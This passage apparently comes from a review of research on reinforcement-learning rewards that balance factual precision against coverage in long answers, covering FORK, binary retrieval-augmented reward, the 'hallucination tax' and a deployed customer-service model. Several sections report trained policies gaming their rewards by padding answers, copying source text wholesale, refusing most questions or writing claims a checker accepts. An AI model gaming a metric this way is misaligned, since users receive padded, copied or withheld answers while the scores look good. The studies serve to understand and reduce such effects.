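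The results don't entirely rule out length as a cause. The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter, but they were probably still around 7,000 characters long, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. But answers from the policy trained with rewritten groups averaged 9,800 characters and were much more appropriate, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Even the best method scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, which is also different from factual correctness. Two multiple-choice exams come closest to testing knowledge. With the weighted sum, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on medical questions but rose from 41.1% to 44.7% on graduate-level science questions. These mixed results give little reason to think that training for coverage makes a model forget facts. The extra false claims in its answers more likely come from how much it writes.

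### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues tackle the added content directly. Their reward, FORK, combines coverage with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about a sentence each and discards greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge identifies the units that contribute to meeting it. The criterion has one credit, which these units share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each.
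3. The judge sets a threshold for the answer. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. A single error makes the whole unit incorrect.
5. A weighted harmonic mean combines precision $P$ with coverage $C$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A value of $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to coverage.

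The earlier ten-sentence answer about the seasons had full coverage and a precision of 0.3, so its FORK reward is 0.46 with $\beta = 1$. Deleting the six sentences of padding about the calendar raises the reward to 0.86, and deleting the error about July as well raises it to 1. If the policy deletes only the error, the reward rises to just 0.50. FORK therefore rewards removing a false claim more in a short answer than in a padded one.

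The researchers compared FORK with two simpler remedies. One added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct and supported. The other had the judge raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. They also tested OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the scores below are for medical prompts.

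| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Factual correctness (1–7) | Length in characters | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 4.90 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.77 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.76 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 24.2% | not reported | 9,106 | 8.5% |
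| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 4.05 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 4.81 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK was the only method that restored most of the lost factual correctness, but its coverage was 3.2 points lower than with the ordinary reward. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 brought coverage back to 35.8% and still gave a precision of 49.0%, though the researchers don't report a factual correctness rating for that version. The drop in coverage was larger on ResearchQA, the benchmark of research questions, where it fell from 64.4% to 58.9% with $\beta = 1.25$.

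The two general criteria left factual correctness unchanged and slightly increased coverage. They may have been ineffective because each one passed or failed the whole answer. An answer of 9,000 characters nearly always contains an unnecessary sentence or a doubtful claim, so every answer in a group is likely to fail both criteria. GRPO then gets no training signal from them. FORK's precision score changes with each sentence, so it can still distinguish a long answer with two errors from one with ten.

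Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria made precision slightly worse. Reweighting can't penalize an error that no criterion covers, and the judge chose new weights for each answer, which may have made the reward less consistent. The revised weights in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't help either, and Yang and colleagues found that giving more weight to criteria on which answers differed did worse than leaving the weights alone. The three schemes were quite different, so a better one may exist.

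FORK's answers were rated slightly lower for factual correctness than the untrained model's (4.81 against 4.90). But they were 45% longer, and the rating is based on the number of errors, so the error rate may have fallen a little.

The comparison also somewhat favors FORK. GPT-5.4 produced the table's ratings and preferences using instructions written by Mahmoud and colleagues, which call for accurate answers without padding, close to what FORK trains for. With different instructions, GPT-5.4 still preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's on 84.8% of prompts, but the researchers didn't report that test for the coverage-only policy.

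FORK's judge has no sources, so it has to check facts from memory. On 40 sample answers, its verdicts on factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with those of three stronger models.

The experiments don't show how much the fact-checking itself contributed, because Ryu and colleagues didn't train a variant that kept the test of necessity and dropped only the test of correctness. FORK's answers were 62% shorter than those of the coverage-only policy, and shorter answers would contain fewer false claims even without fact-checking.

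## Whether rewarding supported claims reduces hallucination

FORK rewards brevity and correct facts together, so its results don't isolate the effect of rewarding supported claims. Wang and colleagues tested this effect more directly in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two models with five different rewards, keeping each model's prompts, training settings and judges the same.

### Five rewards for the same models

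The two small models are Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-8B below). Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document. Wang and colleagues took these prompts from the data for *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which had already found a trade-off between detail and accuracy. The other half came from real conversations with chatbots.

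For each prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash separately listed required and optional points for a good answer. A third model merged the lists into one rubric of up to 25 points. Suppose an answer makes $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones. Its coverage is then

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if a required point is missing} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if all required points are present} \end{cases}$$

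Optional points therefore earn nothing until the answer makes every required one. A judge also labels each sentence for support, using the document if there is one and general knowledge otherwise. $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the number of supported sentences. $V$ is 1 if a judge that is told not to focus on factuality prefers the answer to one by the untrained model.

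| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | $G$ |
| Support, detail and relevance | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1\,V$ |
| Support and coverage | $0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$ |
| Support, coverage and relevance | $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,V$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

The figures in the table below are averages of two judges' verdicts over four tests: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, FActScore's biographies with the Wikipedia article, and the same biographies without it. Each cell gives the share of fully supported answers, then coverage, then the number of factual sentences per answer.

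| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% / 45.9% / 16.0 | 20.6% / 36.4% / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% / 33.4% / 11.7 | 51.2% / 16.3% / 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% / 41.8% / 19.9 | 49.6% / 22.3% / 8.9 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% / 48.0% / 23.0 | 49.9% / 45.7% / 17.3 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% / 49.9% / 24.9 | 38.2% / 46.1% / 17.8 |
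| Coverage only | 9.7% / 54.6% / 36.0 | 14.9% / 52.8% / 34.5 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers left out more of the required content. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect.

Much of this could be an effect of length. If every factual sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be about 92.2% for the untrained DeepSeek-8B, 92.5% for the support-only policy and 94.6% for the coverage-only policy. Nearly all of the support-only policy's improvement could then come from writing 9 factual sentences instead of 19, and the coverage-only policy needn't have become less reliable per sentence. The calculation is rough, because errors cluster and the averages mix four tests. But Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the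 other measures did.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured how length affects a similar score. Across 150 answers, each additional 100 tokens lowered faithfulness by an average of 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rewarding detail did little to restore coverage, possibly because the reward for more detail is small compared with the penalty for an unsupported sentence. Going from 9 supported sentences to 20 adds 0.07 to the reward, while the first unsupported sentence subtracts 1. With the reward for support, coverage and relevance, going from half of the required points to all of them adds 0.16, and an unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5. The policy therefore benefits on average from adding the missing points if the risk of an unsupported sentence is below about 32%, compared with about 7% for the extra detail.

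Wang and colleagues favor the reward that combines support, coverage and relevance. But for DeepSeek-8B, adding relevance to the other two lowered the share of fully supported answers by almost 12 points and raised coverage by less than half a point. A developer who cared mainly about hallucination would have reason to leave relevance out.

### Answers from a document and answers from memory

Results differ greatly between the tests, which the averages do not show. The next table covers only FACTS Grounding and the biographies with the Wikipedia article, the two tests in which the model has a document. Each cell gives fully supported answers, then coverage, calculated from the separate results in the paper.

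| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 29% / 60% | 30% / 59% |
| Support only | 66% / 52% | 74% / 37% |
| Support and coverage | 42% / 78% | 76% / 81% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 44% / 81% | 71% / 74% |
| Coverage only | 14% / 87% | 22% / 86% |

With a document available, rewarding support and coverage together improved both measures for both models. DeepSeek-8B matched its support-only policy on support and covered more than twice as much. Qwen3-4B gained coverage over its support-only policy but gave up a good deal of support.

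Training helped much less when the models wrote biographies from memory. About 10% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported before training, but fewer than 1% were after training with any of the five rewards. Its coverage fell from 39% to 4 or 5%. This test accounts for about 70% of the coverage Qwen lost under the support-only reward, so the loss elsewhere was modest.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing knowledge, which no reward can supply. That explains why scores were low but not why they fell after training, especially under the coverage-only reward, which encourages the model to include content. The fall was nearly the same under all five rewards, so something other than the reward may have caused it, perhaps a difference in how the untrained model was tested.

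On this test too, most DeepSeek-8B policies gave few fully supported answers. The exception was the policy trained for support, detail and relevance, which gave fully supported answers 16% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 41% with GPT-OSS. It did so by writing about three to five factual sentences per biography and covering less than 5% of the content.

The researchers also tested two kinds of task unlike the training prompts. CL-bench grades answers against task-specific checklists. For the creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. Each cell gives the CL-bench score, then the creative writing win rate.

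| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 12.6% / 20.8% | 6.4% / 4.6% |
| Support only | 9.0% / 10.8% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 13.1% / 20.6% | 2.5% / 2.4% |
| Support and coverage | 13.5% / 18.0% | 7.5% / 2.8% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 13.6% / 29.2% | 9.5% / 5.8% |
| Coverage only | 15.9% / 37.6% | 9.2% / 5.6% |

Wang and colleagues prefer the reward with all three parts because it was the only one that beat the untrained model on both tasks and on support, for both models. But neither task measures hallucination. CL-bench resembles the coverage reward, and inventing things is not a fault in a story. The table does show that the support-only reward made both models worse at work that calls for fuller answers.

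### Checking claims without a rubric

A reward can also check claims without a list of required content. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to check each claim in an answer against web search results. They rewrote the system so that it checked an answer in under 5 seconds instead of about 2 minutes, fast enough to use in training. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and $V$ again showing whether a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, the reward is

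$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,V$$

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ setting the weights of detail and relevance. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from memory, without a search tool. It was first trained to imitate its own most precise answers, with written reasoning, and then trained on this reward. The table shows averages over six tests of long factual answers.

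| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
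| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. Its answers contained half as many unsupported claims as before and more supported ones. This is better evidence than a lower error rate alone, because it means a typical answer has fewer unsupported claims in total. The imitation stage had already raised precision to 55.9%, which accounts for nearly half of the 23-point gain.

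Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that it can. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped. Its stated purpose is to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives an answer with a single, supported claim only 0.5, while one with nine supported claims out of ten gets 0.82.

Relevance did suffer. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail encouraged this further, and GPT-4o chose the resulting answers over the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time. The relevance term corrected the problem on average, but unlike a rubric, it can't identify a particular missing point.

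All of these figures come from automatic checkers, and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final precision scores, though in different versions. As described earlier, VeriScore tends to reject true claims. This would affect the untrained and trained models alike, but a policy might also learn to write the kind of claim that VeriScore accepts.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

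In the method that Chen, Asai and colleagues call binary retrieval-augmented reward, an answer earns 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web passages, and 0 if the judge finds one. The reward has no separate terms for detail or relevance. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each training prompt. During training, it selects the passages most relevant to the answer, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them.

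In Qwen3-8B's long answers, the share of claims that the evidence didn't support fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short factual questions, where the model could say "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. These are relative drops of 62% and 43%. The paper's figures of 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers are differences in percentage points.

Most of the reduction in hallucination came from the model declining to answer. After training, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was as high as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

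It is surprising that the model answered anything. "I don't know" contradicts no source, so it always earns 1, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns only $p$ on average. The reward alone therefore favors refusing every question. What prevents this is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the original model's probabilities. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, the ideal policy is

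$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Correct answers and refusals both have a reward of 1, so the ideal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which preserves their ratio, while wrong answers almost disappear. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer to one question 60% of the time, gives a wrong answer 39% of the time and declines 1% of the time. The ideal policy would answer correctly about 98% of the time. If the figures for another question were 2%, 88% and 10%, it would decline about 83% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the formula shows how the model can learn to decline mainly the questions it would have gotten wrong.

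### Why one all-or-nothing reward did less harm

The binary reward seems to have done little harm to other skills. Qwen3-8B's average on ten benchmarks went from 61.6 to 62.2, and its score on AlpacaEval, the general test most sensitive to such training, went from 54.7 to 53.9. The support-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness* is also binary, but it made answers much less detailed. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

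One is what counts as a failure. In the Eiffel Tower example, the sentence about Eiffel's company isn't in the leaflet, so it fails a test for support but passes a test for contradictions. The difference between the tests grows as answers get longer. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being supported and a 97% chance of not being contradicted, a 20-sentence answer passes the support test about 12% of the time and the contradiction test about 54% of the time. Training with the contradiction test therefore puts less pressure on a policy to shorten its answers, but it also doesn't penalize false claims that the retrieved passages don't mention.

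The safeguards differed too. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty and also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the general benchmarks. The model therefore kept its other skills partly because they chose when to stop. Wang and colleagues list neither safeguard among their settings. They penalized answers that were too short to judge, after seeing DeepSeek-8B's answers shrink within a few training steps.

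In a further test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the binary reward also produced short, uninformative answers when $\beta$ was 0.001, but not when it was raised to 0.003. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the right value probably depends on the model.

Even with these safeguards, the binary reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, a larger cut than the support-only reward made in Qwen3-4B's answers. But the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so almost all the lost claims were false or unsupported. Nobody measured coverage, that is, whether the remaining claims were the ones a reader most needed. Most of the ten general benchmarks test mathematics, programming, reasoning or exact instruction following, which a reward for factual answers is unlikely to harm.

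Leniency can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded the percentage of claims that weren't contradicted, the policy added correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Rewarding VeriScore's precision had a similar effect, lowering the AlpacaEval score to 42.2. A single verdict on the whole answer at least gives the policy no reason to offset errors by adding easy facts.

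Together, the results suggest that an all-or-nothing reward can work if the test is lenient and something else keeps the policy close to its original behavior. This is an inference from two projects that used different models and evidence, since neither team trained a model with both tests.

### Copying the source

Shortening and refusal aren't the only ways to raise a support score. When a model has the source in front of it, it can simply copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. If $s_a$ is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, $s_c$ the share of copied ones, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences that are copied, the reward is

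$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so copying more raises the reward even if the model's own writing doesn't improve. For example, if the supported fraction is $s_a = 0.80$ for the model's own sentences and $s_c = 0.95$ for copied ones, increasing the copied proportion from 40% to 70% raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, alone and with two common defenses. The results are for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. An empty sentence is one that needs no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows whether the answers contain the known short answers.

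| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Ordinary GRPO produced an almost perfect score but much worse answers. Penalizing copying led the model to refuse nearly two thirds of the questions, and refusals more than doubled with the KL penalty. A KL penalty therefore doesn't reliably protect every support reward, though it seems to have protected the binary one.

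As a remedy, Pham and colleagues propose crediting only sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question does, and that the passages support. They also compare each sentence with all the others written for that question, instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage.

They tested this with four models on five sets of questions. According to judges not used in training, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the overall quality of the answers about the same as before training.

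Copying isn't always bad. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* describes training models to copy more, because answers with more copied text contained fewer claims that conflicted with the source. Someone who wants the exact wording of a contract may well prefer a quotation. Copying was a smaller problem in the 14-word answers than how much they left out, which a support score doesn't measure.

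The checker can also be unsuitable as a reward. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four claim checkers as rewards for medical question answering. They found that whether a policy could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's scores were distributed during training, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer gets the same score. The checker's accuracy on a separate test didn't determine whether the policy could learn from it.

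### Support and coverage in a live service

The studies so far used small models and automatic judges. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer customers' questions about a company's referral program, then deployed the model.

The researchers had thousands of past replies by human operators, but these were poor examples to imitate. About a quarter of their factual claims lacked full support in the records that the model could consult, often because the operator had seen customer data that the model couldn't. The researchers therefore counted only the supported claims as content that an answer should cover, which amounts to a rubric for each conversation. They first compared simple rewards. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained an unsupported or distorted claim or broke a company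 rule, so the hallucination rate partly measures rule-breaking.

| Reward | Answers with a hallucination | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of supported claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% |

This is the same trade-off as in *From Refuse to Richness*, with a larger model and a practical task. Rewarding coverage alone made hallucinations more common, even though every claim in the rubric had support, because nothing discouraged the model from adding claims outside the rubric.

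The final reward gives precision more influence than F1 does. With precision $p$ and coverage $c$, its core is $p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$. F1 gives 0.67 both to an answer that is fully supported but covers half the content and to one that covers everything but is only half supported. The new formula gives the first 0.65 and the second 0.50. In a version of the reward that also had a bonus for consulting records and a penalty for breaking rules, replacing F1 with this formula lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%.

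Human assessors then reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned the recurring mistakes into ten specific checks, such as whether the answer confuses the inviter with the invited friend. With these checks and penalties for overlong output, the final hallucination rate was 8.6%. The model also gave an actual answer more often than before training (88.9% of cases against 72.3%), so the improvement didn't come from refusing. The tradeoff was that it addressed the customer's need in only 71.5% of cases.

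In a nine-day trial with real customers, experts found critical errors in 0.9% of the reviewed conversations for the version trained with the reward, compared with 3.1% for a version trained by imitating GPT-5.5. The two versions closed similar shares of conversations without a human operator (84.4% and 82.2%). This is the strongest evidence here that such a reward reduces errors people care about, because humans judged the answers. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of checking support, since the final reward also included the bonus, the rules and the assessors' checks.

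Other results are harder to interpret. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* reports a 72% lower hallucination rate in answers about advertising, but that project improved both the reward and the search for evidence. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rewards key facts that several sources confirm, and reports higher recall and better support.

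### The hallucination tax

It helps to compare these rewards with a reward that ignores hallucination. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave the models questions that had no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

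Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterward. The other models also declined less often, and the researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. A reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing. The researchers count any answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, so their figures don't show how often answers to answerable questions contain false claims.

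The remedy was to make some of the training problems unanswerable and give a refusal the full reward on those. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the problems. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the trained model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85% on the easiest set and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to decline only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Raising the share to 50% lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on answerable problems from 36% to 25%.

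The training seemed to transfer to factual questions. On SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals rose from 9% to 99%. But all of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would get the same score. The result shows that the model became more cautious, but not that it got better at judging which factual questions to decline.

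Chen, Kulikov and colleagues later found a similar pattern in long answers, though their comparisons are less controlled. DeepSeek-R1's precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%. Their own model also reasons at length before answering and was trained with reinforcement learning, but its precision rose. Neither long reasoning nor reinforcement learning, then, necessarily makes a model less factual.

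Chen, Asai and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards. When the reward was a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, the rate of unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, whereas the binary reward lowered it. They also tested the model on PopQA, whose questions do have answers. With the binary reward, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was declining selectively, even though its training set contained no deliberately unanswerable questions.
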